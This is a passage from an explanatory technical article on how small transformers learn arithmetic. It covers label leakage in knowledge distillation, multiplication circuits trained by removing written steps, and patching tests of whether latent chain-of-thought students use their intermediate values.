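Students of the teacher that had learned the rule needed less data and generalised almost at once. In one run, a student trained on 30% of the teacher's sums, or 9% of all possible sums, and generalised to the rest after a few passes.

Low temperatures made the teacher irrelevant. When an answer's logit is one point below the top answer's, it gets 90% of the top answer's probability at a temperature of 10, but only about 1/22,000 at 0.1, so the soft label is practically just the right answer. At 0.1, students with enough data grokked by themselves and surpassed a memorising teacher on new sums, but students with 70% of the teacher's data did not. Those students had 21% of all possible sums, which fits earlier evidence. *When Data Falls Short* (Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi, 2025) found that similar transformers do not grok on 25% or less without a teacher.

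The student that surpasses its teacher learned to add from the correct answers, and distillation contributed nothing that ordinary training would not have. Soft labels from a memorising teacher at high temperature hindered learning, because they trained the student to match a function that did not follow the rule. Behrens and Zdeborová found the same pattern with MLPs instead of transformers.

### Random labels and the identifiability threshold

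A memorising teacher may already hold part of the rule, as Swaroop's networks did, and its students might use that part to recover withheld sums. Behrens and Zdeborová excluded this possibility by using data with no rule. They drew random inputs and gave each one a random label, so students could get a withheld label right only through the teacher or by luck. In an example with points on a plane and 20 classes, students trained on the plain labels of 60% of the points got about 6% of the other points right. Students trained on soft labels got about 66% right.

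A tiny linear teacher makes it less mysterious. Suppose it multiplies two input numbers by the weights 2 and −1 and adds the results, and that a positive total means class A and a negative one class B. It gives the input (1, 1) a score of 1, (1, 3) a score of −1, and (2, 3) a score of 1. A student that sees only the classes of the first two inputs cannot work out the third. The weights 1 and −0.9 would fit both of those classes and put (2, 3) in class B. A student that sees the scores has two equations with two unknowns:

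w₁ + w₂ = 1

w₁ + 3w₂ = −1

The only solution is 2 and −1, the same values as the teacher's, so this student also puts (2, 3) in class A, even though that answer was withheld from it.

A linear teacher with d weights can generally be determined from d independent scores. If the teacher has memorised n examples and the student sees a share ρ of them, the student can identify the teacher once ρn reaches d, or n/d reaches 1/ρ. Behrens and Zdeborová call this the identifiability threshold. A linear model with two classes can memorise at most about 2d random labels, so complete recovery of a memorising teacher's answers is possible only when n/d lies between 1/ρ and 2. This requires the student to see more than half the data. In their simulations with d = 1,600 and ρ = 0.8, the predicted threshold was n/d = 1.25, and students got more than 99% of withheld answers right at about 1.26. Below the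 threshold, students could still do somewhat better than chance.

Networks with a hidden layer behaved less smoothly. In experiments with 100 classes, some students memorised the soft labels, which leaked some of the withheld answers. Others matched the teacher's whole function. At one dataset size, students switched from memorising to matching the function partway through training, and their accuracy on training and withheld examples jumped to 100% together. Just before the jump, their training accuracy was similar to that of control students whose soft labels the researchers had shuffled among inputs of the same class. Shuffling keeps the right answer ranked first but breaks the link between an input and the rest of its label. The similar accuracy suggests that the students had been storing labels one by one until the jump.

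Much of the leaked information was in the small probabilities. Setting even the smallest of the 100 entries in each soft label to zero badly hurt students that would otherwise have matched their teachers. Removing all the training examples of one class reduced accuracy on that class only slightly, as with Hinton and colleagues' missing 3s, but removing that class's entry from the other classes' soft labels reduced it a lot. Developers who distil language models often keep only the few largest probabilities for each token. *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (2026) restates that the top k entries cannot determine the rest of the teacher's distribution at that position unless k exceeds the width of the teacher's final hidden state.

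Behrens and Zdeborová also tried GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The teacher memorised 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each randomly assigned to one of 1,000 classes. Students trained on 20%, 50% and 80% of the sequences classified 21%, 52% and 65% of the withheld sequences correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The leakage was large, but no setting they tried led to full recovery.

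### Which answers to hold out

A researcher who split the memorising teacher's 3,830 sums into a training set and a test set could wrongly conclude from a student's 100% test score that it had learned to add. Testing the student on sums that neither model had seen would reveal the error. The test problems have to be new to the teacher as well as the student, which is hard to arrange when the teacher is a language model whose training data only its developer can inspect.

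The danger may be smaller in ordinary language models than these experiments suggest. Borkar, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models*, distilled a model with 12 billion parameters into one with 1.4 billion and counted the passages each model could continue word for word. The teacher had memorised 1,955 passages that a similar small model trained without a teacher had not. The student reproduced 18 of them. Overall, it memorised less than half as much as that small model, and raising the temperature reduced its memorisation further.

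That last result looks like the reverse of what Behrens and Zdeborová found because the two set-ups measure different things. Borkar and colleagues' student trained on the same passages as its teacher, and softer targets rewarded it less for reproducing the exact next word. In the modular-addition experiments, the student never trained on the withheld sums, so the softer targets were its only source of information about them. The language-model student was also much smaller than its teacher, and probably far too small to copy its whole function. Full recovery of withheld answers may occur only in small models of matching size, but the GPT-2 result is a reason not to rule out partial recovery in larger ones.

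### Looking for the waves inside the student

Behrens and Zdeborová measured outputs only. The student that learned quickly from the rule-learning teacher must have a way of adding that works on new sums, but their results do not establish that it uses waves, let alone the teacher's waves. Nor do they say much about compression, since teacher and student had the same size in the modular-addition experiments. (In the random-label experiments they did vary the student's width, and narrower students tended to recover more withheld answers in cases where the student had not matched the teacher.)

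Waves are a reasonable guess, and networks can use them in more than one way. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two methods, both of which compute the sum by any sensible standard. In the clock method, described above, the network adds the two angles. In the pizza method, it averages the two points on the circle and works out the answer from the direction of the midpoint, which lies inside the circle. The pizza method multiplies each wave in the logits by |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, so the network is less confident when the two numbers lie on nearly opposite sides of the circle. A transformer with ordinary attention used the clock method, and one with its attention held constant used the pizza method.

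Zhong and colleagues distinguish the methods partly by how strongly the correct answer's logit depends on a−b. That check could mislead for a distilled student, because training at a high temperature pushes the student to copy its teacher's pattern of logits, whatever method it uses to produce them.

A proper test would train two students from identical random weights on the same sums, one on the soft labels of the teacher that learned the rule and the other on correct answers alone. Both should train on all 3,830 sums, since the student without a teacher would never grok on a small share. The researcher would look in each student's MLP for directions that follow cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), then remove them. If a student uses these waves to add, its accuracy on sums new to both models should collapse, while removing an equal number of random frequencies should have little effect. *Grokking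 Can Be Steered* (2026) describes a control of this kind for the input weights, averaged over 20 random draws per network.

A further test, similar to patching the carry in 27 + 35, would be harder to pass by accident. On 50 + 80, which gives 17, the researcher could rotate the student's state at every key frequency by the angle that corresponds to 10. The answer should change to 27, and the same rotation should add 10 to the answer of any other sum.

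The frequencies a student uses could reveal its teacher's influence. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, found that networks trained on tasks of this type learn the same general method but differ in the particular version they use. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, traced such differences to the random starting weights, which favour one frequency in each neuron before training. There are 56 distinct frequencies modulo 113 and about 3.8 million ways to choose five of them. If the distilled student used the teacher's five and its twin used a different set, the student's match with the teacher would be unlikely to be a coincidence.

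Even so, the match would have to appear in the student's early layers and hold up under the ablations. The teacher's soft labels consist mostly of those five waves, so any student that imitates them closely will have the same frequencies in its logits. Even a full match would not show whether the student needed the teacher to find the wave method or would have found it anyway with different frequencies.

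Singh and colleagues have the most suggestive result on that point. They distilled a teacher that had grokked addition modulo 113 into a student that had to add modulo 107. On 20% of the possible sums, training without the teacher did not produce generalisation even after 30,000 steps, whereas the distilled student generalised quickly. The student could not simply have copied its teacher's waves, because the angles for 107 differ from those for 113. Singh and colleagues tracked accuracy, loss and the size of the weights, but not the student's final circuit.

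## Four-digit multiplication in a two-layer transformer

Multiplying two four-digit numbers is harder for a transformer than adding on a clock, but here researchers did examine the student's circuit. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer with four attention heads per layer on 80,800 products. At first, every training example included written working between the question and the answer. After each pass through the data, the researchers deleted eight more tokens of working, until the model had to go straight from the question to the answer. The finished model got all 1,000 test products right.

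The same model trained on questions and answers alone got about 1% of products right, and it was no better after 60 passes. A model with 12 layers did just as badly. Both got about 80% of individual digits right, so scoring them by digit would have made them look fairly competent.

The successful student learns from written working, not from the outputs of a larger network. A program can generate the steps, so the training needs no soft labels or temperature. For 8331 × 5015, the working multiplies 8331 by each digit of 5015, which gives the rows 41,655, 83,310, 0 and 41,655,000, and keeps a running total. All numbers start with their units digit, so the student writes its answer from right to left, as people do by hand. The finished student writes none of the working and, unlike some other students, has no extra hidden vectors to reason in before it answers. It may carry out the same steps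 internally or use another method.

### Where the method came from

The first version of this method did use a teacher network. In *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation*, Deng, Prasad and colleagues (2023) trained a teacher to write out its working, then trained a student to answer using some of the teacher's hidden states, one vector per layer. A third model, the emulator, learned to predict those vectors from the question alone, so the student no longer needed the teacher. Finally, they joined the emulator to the student and trained the pair on the right answers. With the 12-layer GPT-2 Small, the pair got 97% of four-digit products right but only 10% of five-digit ones. With the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium, it got 96% right on both.

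The last stage, joint training, allowed the pair to depart from the teacher's method. On school word problems, the researchers translated the emulator's predictions into words. These words resembled the teacher's steps before joint training but made no sense afterwards, although accuracy had risen from 9.4% to 21.9%.

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, dropped the teacher and the emulator. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the usual name for written reasoning steps.) Call the question x, the tokens of working z(1) to z(m), and the answer y. Once the first s tokens of working have gone, the loss is

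loss = −ln P( y, z(s+1), …, z(m) | x )

and s rises in stages from 0 to m. For 12 × 34, the model starts by writing 48 + 360 before 408, then loses that line one token at a time from the left. At each stage it has to manage without only a little more of the working than before. The pace and the order both matter. On seven-digit products, the results were worse when the researchers deleted 16 tokens per pass instead of 8, or deleted from the end. With the full method, GPT-2 Small reached 100% on four-digit products and 99% on nine-digit ones. *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) gives a theoretical account of such staged removal for a simpler task, the parity of a string of bits.

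Without writing out intermediate steps, GPT-2 Small got 29% of four-digit products right and GPT-2 Medium got 76%, so ordinary training does not always fail as badly as it did for Bai and colleagues. Both GPT-2 models had already learned from ordinary text, and they trained on ten times as many products as Bai and colleagues used.

### Columns, carries and the running value

Long multiplication can go column by column instead of row by row. Number the digits of the two factors from the units, as a(0), a(1), … and b(0), b(1), …. For each column k of the answer:

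s(k) = Σ a(i)·b(j), over all pairs with i + j = k

v(k) = s(k) + r(k−1)

c(k) = v(k) mod 10

r(k) = ⌊v(k)/10⌋

Here s is the column sum, r is the carry (zero before the first column), v is the running value and c is the digit of the answer. For 47 × 86:

| Column | Digit products | Column sum | Carry in | Running value | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7×6 | 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
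| 1 | 4×6 + 7×8 | 80 | 4 | 84 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 4×8 | 32 | 8 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | none | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The digits, read upwards, give 4042. Changing 47 to 46 changes every digit of the answer, to 3956, so the units digit of a factor can affect the thousands digit of the answer. With four-digit factors, the digit in column 3 depends on ten digit products, and a carry can be as large as 35. The running value summarizes these products and carries, so a model that has it can get the digit by taking the remainder after division by 10.

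The written working goes row by row and never includes column sums, so a student model that uses them internally has not just learned to do the written steps silently.

### What Bai and colleagues found inside

Bai and colleagues measured how strongly each input digit affects the score of each output digit. In the successful student, every output digit depends on all the input digits it should. In the model trained without worked steps, the middle output digits don't depend on some of the input digits they should. This is causal evidence, but only about how outputs depend on inputs. Any student that gets every product right must respond to all the digits that matter, whatever its method, so the measurement is more useful for explaining why the other model fails.

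A linear probe could also read the running value from the student's internal states, but this does not show that the student uses it. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) describes language models in which probes could read the carry but interventions could not control it. In 64 pairs of problems, copying internal states from one problem to the other never produced the complete answer that a changed carry should give, though the researchers may have copied states at the wrong places.

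The attention patterns suggest how the student gathers the information for each output digit. The digit in column 2, for example, depends on six digit products: one from column 0, two from column 1 and three from its own column. In the first layer, heads at earlier positions in the sequence each attend to a pair of input digits and store a combination of the two at that position. In the second layer, heads at the position that produces the output digit attend to those earlier positions and collect the stored combinations. These connections form a tree, with the output digit at the root, the storage positions as branches and the input digits as leaves. This lets a network with only two layers use earlier positions in the sequence to store intermediate results.

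An attention head can store a digit product without multiplying. When it attends to two digits, it outputs a weighted sum of two vectors, one for each digit. Each digit has ten possible vectors, so there are 100 possible sums, and the set of them is called a Minkowski sum. If these 100 points are far enough apart, each one identifies its pair of digits, and an MLP can map the point for 7 and 8 to 56.

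Again, this evidence shows which positions the heads attend to, but not whether the student's answer depends on them. Bai and colleagues' case for the tree would be stronger if replacing one stored pair with another changed the answer by the right amount. For example, replacing a stored "7 and 8" with "7 and 9" should add 7 to its column sum and change the later digits accordingly.

The student represents digits with waves, as networks do in modular addition, but its waves suit base ten. One wave repeats every five digits, so 0 and 5 have the same angle, as do 1 and 6, and so on. Another separates even digits from odd ones. Together they arrange the digits in a pentagonal prism, with 0, 6, 2, 8, 4 around one pentagon and 5, 1, 7, 3, 9 at the matching corners of the other.

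Six wave terms account for 84% of the variation in the student's digit embeddings and 99% in its last hidden layer. The 84% is less impressive than it looks, because six terms fitted to ten unrelated numbers would account for about 56% on average. Bai and colleagues also report a perfect fit when they add the remaining frequencies, but any ten numbers would then fit perfectly. The 99% is far above chance, but it may partly reflect the embeddings, since the researchers projected the hidden states onto them before fitting the waves.

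The geometry also describes only how the student represents digits. *Beyond the Readout* (Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues, 2026) found 22 directions that control the answers to sums in Gemma4-12B, a much larger model. The 11 most wave-like of these accounted for only 23% of the effect, compared with 84% in Llama3.1-8B. A model can therefore contain waves but do much of its arithmetic along other directions.

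### Patching the carry in a similar model

A causal test of the carry exists for a different multiplication model. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained a six-layer transformer with 4.8 million parameters on a million four-digit products, with no intermediate steps at any stage. It got 1% right when the digits were packed together and 89%, in the best of three runs, when they were separated by spaces. A plausible reason is that each space gives the model a position used only to prepare the next digit.

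At these positions, the internal states lie on a ring, with the angle corresponding to the carry. Satariyan and colleagues paired problems with the same column sum but different carries, copied the state at one space from the first problem to the second, and checked the digit that followed. For column 3, changing the carry from 10 to 5 gave the predicted digit in 46% of cases after the third layer, 67% after the fourth and 84% after the fifth. Copying the state at any other single position at those layers had almost no effect. In the next three columns, copying the state at the digit's own space worked only partly. For two of them, the model seems to assemble the carry at the neighbouring space first.

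Satariyan and colleagues acknowledge that matching the column sums leaves it unclear whether the copied state holds the carry, the running value or the finished digit. If two problems have the same column sum but different carries, their running values also differ, and usually their finished digits do too, so copying any of the three would give the predicted result. Pairs with different column sums would distinguish the carry from the other two. For example, in the tens column of 47 × 86, the column sum is 80 and the carry is 4. In 23 × 45, the column sum is 22 and the carry is 1, so the running value is 23 and the digit is 3. If a state copied from 23 × 45 into 47 × 86 holds only the carry, the tens digit should become 1, because 80 + 1 = 81. If the state holds the running value or the finished digit, the tens digit should become 3.

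Whether the state holds the carry or the running value matters little here, since both are intermediate quantities. The states after the fourth layer are arranged by carry and group by digit only after the last layer, which is evidence against the more serious alternative, that they hold the finished digit. So this model very probably computes with carries, at least in some columns. That makes the same conclusion more plausible for Bai and colleagues' student, which solves the same task more accurately, but doesn't establish it, because the two models differ in depth, training and the direction in which they write the answer.

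### Training on the running value

Bai and colleagues also taught the two-layer model to multiply without any written working. They attached a linear readout to each of two attention heads in the second layer and trained it to give the running value for each of the answer's eight digits. If z(h,k) is the readout from head h for digit k, the total loss is

L = L(next token) + λ · ½ Σₕ ⅛ Σₖ ( z(h,k) − v(k) )²

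where λ sets the weight of the extra term. With this addition, the model got 99% of products right.

The experiment shows that encouraging the model to represent the running value during training causes it to learn multiplication almost perfectly, when it otherwise fails to learn it. It does not show that the student trained on written working also relies on the running value. The two models have similar attention patterns, but the second also has a head that attends to all the digits it needs at once.

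The second model had help in learning, because the extra loss supplied eight exact intermediate results for every problem, each one simple step away from a digit of the answer. A useful test would be to train the model with a different extra target, such as the column sums without the carries. If the model succeeded with that target, it would suggest that training needs some help in connecting distant digits, and that the running value is one of several quantities that can provide it.

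Ordinary training fails in this two-layer model even though the model can represent a solution. Bai and colleagues attribute this to a local optimum, a state that small changes to the weights do not improve. Gradually removing written steps is one way past it, but other training choices also work. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, cites work by Qiu and colleagues that raised accuracy on five-digit products from 0% to 99.9% by combining such choices, including the order of the digits and the balance of the training examples. The written steps therefore helped this student learn to multiply, but a transformer can learn the task without them.

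Wei disputes the diagnosis, arguing that distant digits matter only because the transformer receives the numbers as a line of digits and has a fixed number of layers. If the digit products are laid out on a two-dimensional grid, each step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 parameters that applies one local rule repeatedly learned multiplication this way from binary numbers of two to six digits, then made no errors in tests on numbers of up to 4,096 binary digits. This is consistent with Bai and colleagues' account of their student, which receives its numbers as a line of digits and has only two layers.

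### Why the student cannot be a lookup table

There are 9,000 four-digit numbers, so there are 81 million possible questions. Because the order of the factors doesn't change the product, a lookup table would need only about 40.5 million entries. At up to 26.6 bits per eight-digit answer, the whole table would take about 1.1 billion bits.

To estimate how much a transformer can store, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained models on random sequences, which contain no pattern to learn, and found that they memorised about 3.6 bits per parameter (*How much do language models memorize?*, 2025). A two-layer GPT-2 with the standard width of 768 has about 50 million parameters (*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, 2025). If Bai and colleagues' student is that wide, it could store about 180 million bits, or a sixth of the table. This estimate is generous,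 because only about 14 million of those parameters are in the two layers, and most of the rest represent vocabulary. Even GPT-2 Small, with 117 million parameters, could store only about two-fifths of the table.

Other estimates of storage capacity are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites 2 bits per parameter for factual knowledge, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) estimates about 0.8 for small transformers trained on random labels. At either figure, the student could hold less than a tenth of the table. A perfect score on 1,000 random products means that the student's accuracy over all products is very probably above 99.5%, so storing part of the table would not be enough.

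The student could easily store the answers to its training products, which are about 0.1% of the total and would take about 2 million bits, but those answers could not explain its score on the test products. The storage argument also rules out a complete table, however the student might have obtained it, including through leaks like those in modular addition.

The argument does not exclude smaller tables. The student could store all the products of a four-digit number and a single digit in about 1.5 million bits, then look up four of them and add them. It could also store just the 100 products of single digits. In either case, it would still have to compute the final answer from the stored products.

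Heuristics like those in Llama3-8B are harder to rule out, as they are for sums. They would have to combine very precisely to get all eight digits right every time. Imprecise heuristics seem more likely to produce something like the failed model, which got 80% of digits and 1% of products right. But the storage argument doesn't rule out that a network could learn a large and accurate set of heuristics.

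Problems unlike the training data would be a better test. In *Learning through Internalization* (2026), transformers became less accurate on inputs from a different distribution as training removed more of the written steps. Bai and colleagues drew their test products from the same source as the training products, so a heuristic that works for typical four-digit numbers would have passed. One could instead test the student on products such as 1021 × 1022, in which no column produces a carry, since these are rare among randomly chosen products. A student that follows the column rule should solve them easily, while one that relies on the usual size of a carry would tend to add carries that are not there.

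## A three-layer student that reasons in hidden vectors

The multiplication student has to reach its answer in one pass through two layers. Other students run through several extra steps before answering, without writing them out. *CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to distill written reasoning into such steps. It works well on school word problems, but because the reasoning is no longer written out, the output gives no hint of whether the student follows the reasoning steps at all. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, looked for those reasoning steps inside a three-layer student, on a task simple enough that they could calculate every intermediate value.

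### One model as teacher and student

In CODI, a single network is both teacher and student. As the teacher, it reads a question, writes out the steps and gives the answer. As the student, it reads the same question followed by a start marker. It then takes its final-layer vector at that position, passes it through a small MLP and feeds the result back in as the next input, where a word would normally go. It does this six times, reads an end marker and gives its answer.

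The six hidden vectors have no targets of their own. The student learns from the right answer and from the teacher's internal state just before the answer, which in the word problems is the colon in "The answer is:". By that point the teacher has read all its written steps, so its state there should reflect them. The loss has three terms:

L = α · L(teacher) + β · L(student) + γ · (1/M) Σₗ | h(teacher, l) − h(student, l) |

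The teacher and student terms are ordinary next-token losses. The last term compares the two states h at each of the M layers, and its gradient pulls the student's state towards the teacher's but not the reverse. Shen and colleagues also removed the last written step from the teacher's examples. Otherwise the teacher could copy the answer from that step, and the student would be trained to match the state that results from copying.

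On GSM8k, a collection of school word problems, a GPT-2 student trained this way got 43.7% right. The same model got 44.1% when it wrote out its steps and 19.1% when it answered immediately. The student got 24.5% without the matching term, and 31.7% when the last written step was left in. So the matching helps on these problems, but it applies at a single position and doesn't determine how the student reaches the right state there.

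### Two steps with a known middle value

Liang and Pan's student has two attention heads in each of its three layers. It receives a list of numbers x(1), x(2), … and has to update a running value:

s(1) = x(1)

s(t) = s(t−1) · x(t) + 1 (mod 50)

For the inputs 6, 9 and 3, the running value starts at 6. The next value is 6 × 9 + 1 = 55, which is 5 modulo 50, and the answer is 5 × 3 + 1 = 16. The teacher writes down the 5 before the answer, whereas the student has only its six vectors. The training set contained 2,500 of the 117,649 problems of this length, so the student cannot have stored most of the answers.

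Liang and Pan looked for the middle value with the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an internal state to see which number that state makes most likely. Across the six vectors, the correct middle value had a mean probability of 0.36 to 0.71, compared with 0.02 for guessing. Linear probes recovered the value from all six vectors almost perfectly.

They then tested whether the student uses it. Doubling the second input turns 6, 9, 3 into 6, 18, 3, which changes the middle value to 9 and the answer to 28. They patched states from the original run into this one, one at a time, to see which would restore the original answer, 16. They also copied in a state from a different problem with the same last input and checked whether the student gave that problem's answer. Finally, they let the answer position read only one marker or vector at a time.

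| Position | Original answers restored by patching | Answers switched to the other problem's | Accuracy when this is the only position left to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start marker | up to 100% | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Vector 1 | about 80% | 80.1% | 87% |
| Vector 2 | about 70% | 71.5% | 97% |
| Vector 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 47% |
| Vector 6 | 0% | 0% | 28% |

The 100% at the start marker comes from patching after the second layer, before the student has produced its first hidden vector. So the student probably works out the middle value while it reads the question, and the vectors mostly hold it and pass it on. The student is still computing, but the extra steps seem to do less of the computation than their name suggests.

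The last input reaches the answer position directly, through several attention heads that attend to it. When Liang and Pan doubled the last input instead, patching any of the six vectors restored none of the answers, but patching the answer position after the second layer restored all of them. In the example, the 5 arrives through the vectors and the 3 directly from the question, and the student combines them at the answer position.

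This second result also rules out an explanation that the switching test left open. The two problems in each pair end in the same input, so the test would also have succeeded if the vectors held the other problem's finished answer. But a finished answer depends on the last input, so if the vectors held it, patching them would have repaired the runs in which the last input was wrong.

The test would be cleaner if the donor problem had a different last input. The inputs 7, 3, 8 give a middle value of 22 and an answer of 27. Copying that middle value into the run on 6, 9, 3 should produce 22 × 3 + 1 = 67, which is 17 modulo 50 and is the answer to neither problem. *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of patching on a transformer that had to link two facts through an unstated middle one.

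### Readable but idle positions

A probe on the sixth vector reads the middle value almost perfectly, yet replacing that vector doesn't change the answer. Someone who relied on the probe might wrongly conclude that the sixth vector plays a part in the computation. Or they might try to steer the student by changing that vector, see no effect, and conclude that the student never uses the middle value, although the same intervention on the first vector would usually have worked. If something altered the sixth vector to read 22, a monitor based on the probe would report 22 while the student answered 16.

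A position that is idle in ordinary use may still serve as a backup when something damages the main route. When the answer position could read only the sixth vector, the student still got 28% of answers right, and with only the fourth it got 80%. The late vectors apparently hold usable copies, but the student normally uses the earlier ones. Patching a late copy does nothing because the earlier copies are still wrong.

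Ye and colleagues give a starker example of information being present before a model can use it. Early in training, their transformer had memorised its training questions but could not answer new combinations of the same facts. At that stage, the logit lens could read the correct middle entity from the hidden state in 92.1% of cases where the entity came from facts used in the two-step training questions. But patching that state into another question almost never gave the expected answer until the model had learned to generalise.

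The same issue affects the evidence from word problems. When a CODI student correctly solved a problem with one intermediate result, Shen and colleagues could read that result from the vectors 97.1% of the time. In *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026) recovered complete reference solutions for 65–93% of correct answers, depending on the model, and took this as a sign that the models often follow the expected steps. But in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) examined a control that reads fixed, learned tokens in place of fed-back vectors. They could read intermediate results from this control even more often than from CODI.

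Aswal and colleagues got better evidence by removing the vectors altogether. CODI's accuracy on word problems fell from 41.8% to 25.6%, so it does use them there. On a task that required following links between categories, it scored 80.0% with or without them. Neither result shows which steps the vectors carry out. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) found that changing one vector often affects much later vectors more than the next one, which a simple chain of steps would not produce.

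### Four steps and more

With three updates, Liang and Pan's student usually forms both intermediate values, one early in the vectors and the other near the end marker. In some training runs, only the value near the end marker appears.

In problems with four or more updates, only the last value before the answer, or sometimes the last two, can be read reliably. This remains true for problems with 31 updates. Liang and Pan varied the number of hidden vectors from 1 to 20 and the number of layers from 2 to 7 on the longest problems, and found much the same pattern.

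Changing the modulus made a much bigger difference. The last middle value stayed readable with composite moduli, such as 50, but with prime moduli it vanished and accuracy fell sharply. The table gives the student's accuracy over problems with 1 to 32 inputs, and the accuracy of an ordinary transformer with no written or hidden steps.

| Modulus | Average bits erased per update | CODI student | Transformer without steps |
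|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 1.38 | 91.1% | 45.6% |
| 42 | 1.33 | 66.4% | 35.7% |
| 45 | 1.07 | 67.1% | 39.9% |
| 50 | 0.96 | 44.0% | 25.8% |
| 44 | 0.96 | 34.2% | 18.4% |
| 46 | 0.59 | 16.7% | 5.9% |
| 49 | 0.35 | 20.0% | 8.5% |
| 41 (prime) | 0 | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| 43 (prime) | 0 | 8.6% | 5.3% |
| 47 (prime) | 0 | 8.3% | 2.1% |

The scores on prime moduli overstate what the student learned. A student that solved every problem with one or two inputs and guessed on the rest would score about 8.5% on modulus 41, if each length were equally common. So the student has apparently learned only to copy a number and to make one update. A model that wrote out its steps scored above 90% on every modulus except 43, where it scored 29%, perhaps because of a bad training run.

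### Updates that erase earlier inputs

Liang and Pan explain the difference by compressibility, meaning how much of the past a model can forget without losing the answer. Suppose the running value is s and the next two inputs are 4 and 25. The updates give

(4s + 1) × 25 + 1 = 100s + 26

Modulo 50, the 100s term is zero, so the result is 26 whatever s was. For example, the running value goes from 7 to 29 to 26, or from 12 to 49 to 26. No input before the 4 affects the result, so a student that ignored them all would still get the right result.

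Modulo 41, the same two inputs give 18s + 26. Each of the 41 possible starting values leads to a different result (7 leads to 29, and 12 leads to 37), so every earlier input still affects the result.

Multiplying by x merges the possible values in groups of d, where d is the largest number that divides both x and the modulus. When x is 25 and the modulus is 50, d is 25, so the 50 possible values merge into two. If all values were equally likely beforehand, this would erase log₂ d bits. With a prime modulus and inputs that are never zero, d is always 1, so no values merge.

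The second column of the table gives the average of log₂ d over the possible inputs. This average orders the moduli by difficulty better than the split into prime and composite does, and both models' scores almost follow that order. It also explains why 46 and 49 are nearly as hard as the primes. Only multiples of 7 erase anything modulo 49, and modulo 46 nearly every merging update merges values only in pairs. For modulus 50, the answer depends on only about the last ten inputs on average, so a problem with 31 updates is usually much shorter than it appears.

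Liang and Pan checked that this was not specific to multiplication by replacing the updates with eight fixed lookup tables on 50 states and varying how many of the tables merged states. With seven or nine updates, the last middle value was readable if some tables merged states, but not if all were one-to-one.

Still, compressibility can't be the whole explanation. A prime modulus prevents the student from skipping the early updates, but it doesn't require the student to remember more at any moment, since the running value is always one of 41 numbers. Liang and Pan found no reliable middle value modulo 41 even with two updates, although the student could form middle values for up to four updates when all eight lookup tables were one-to-one. Those tables have 400 entries in total, while the updates modulo 41 have 1,640 different cases. With 2,500 training problems per length, the student may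 not have learned to multiply modulo 41.

### Exact shortcuts and failing ones

A student that never forms the expected middle values may still be computing. In the example with 6, 9 and 3, the two updates are "multiply by 9 and add 1" and "multiply by 3 and add 1". One can merge them before looking at the 6:

3 × (9s + 1) + 1 = 27s + 4

For s = 6 this gives 166, which is 16 modulo 50. The calculation never produces the middle value 5, but its answer is right for every starting number. Longer lists of updates can be merged in pairs, then in pairs of pairs, so 31 updates need only five rounds.

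Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, proved that this idea works for any automaton, which is a system with a finite number of states and a fixed update for each input symbol. Liang and Pan's task fits this definition. Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as an exact simulation of an automaton whose number of layers grows more slowly than the number of updates. They showed that transformers can always represent a shortcut whose number of layers grows only with the logarithm of the number of updates, even for prime moduli. An exact shortcut for the student's hardest problems therefore exists, but a three-layer student may not have room for it and may not learn it in training.

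Such a shortcut is still real computation, because the answer depends on the merged multipliers and the rule holds for any inputs. However, the merged multipliers are not the quantities the teacher writes down.

Learned versions can be less reliable than the exact method. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on 19 automata with sequences of 100 inputs, and for each automaton the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences from the same source. One of the tasks was parity, which a transformer can solve exactly by counting the 1s with attention and using an MLP to decide whether the count is odd. About half the bits were 1s in training, and accuracy fell as that share changed, probably because the MLP had only learned the parity of counts it had seen.

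Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, found a shortcut that is wrong even in principle. They trained a 12-layer GPT-2 on chains of sums modulo 23, such as a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b, and had it answer without writing any steps. When the equations always came in order, the model solved every problem with up to five steps and about 90% of those with seven, more steps than any training problem had. Patching showed that the model passed each intermediate result on to the next equation.

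When Lin and colleagues shuffled the equations in training, accuracy on five-step problems fell to about 40%. The model did well when it could combine the numbers using the signs printed next to them, a surface cue that gives the right answer when no equation subtracts a variable, as in 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9. If the middle equation is b = 3 − a instead of b = a − 3, the 6 and the 2 have to change sign, and the answer becomes 3 − 6 − 2 + 4 = −1, or 22 modulo 23. On five-step problems in their original order, accuracy was 92% when no equation subtracted a variable, 20% when one did and 4% when two did.

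### Where the CODI student falls

With two or three updates, the student most resembles Lin and colleagues' model trained on ordered equations. It forms the middle value, its answer depends on that value, and it combines the value correctly with the last input on problems that are mostly new. We don't know whether it could handle updates in a shuffled order, because Liang and Pan's inputs always follow the order of the calculation.

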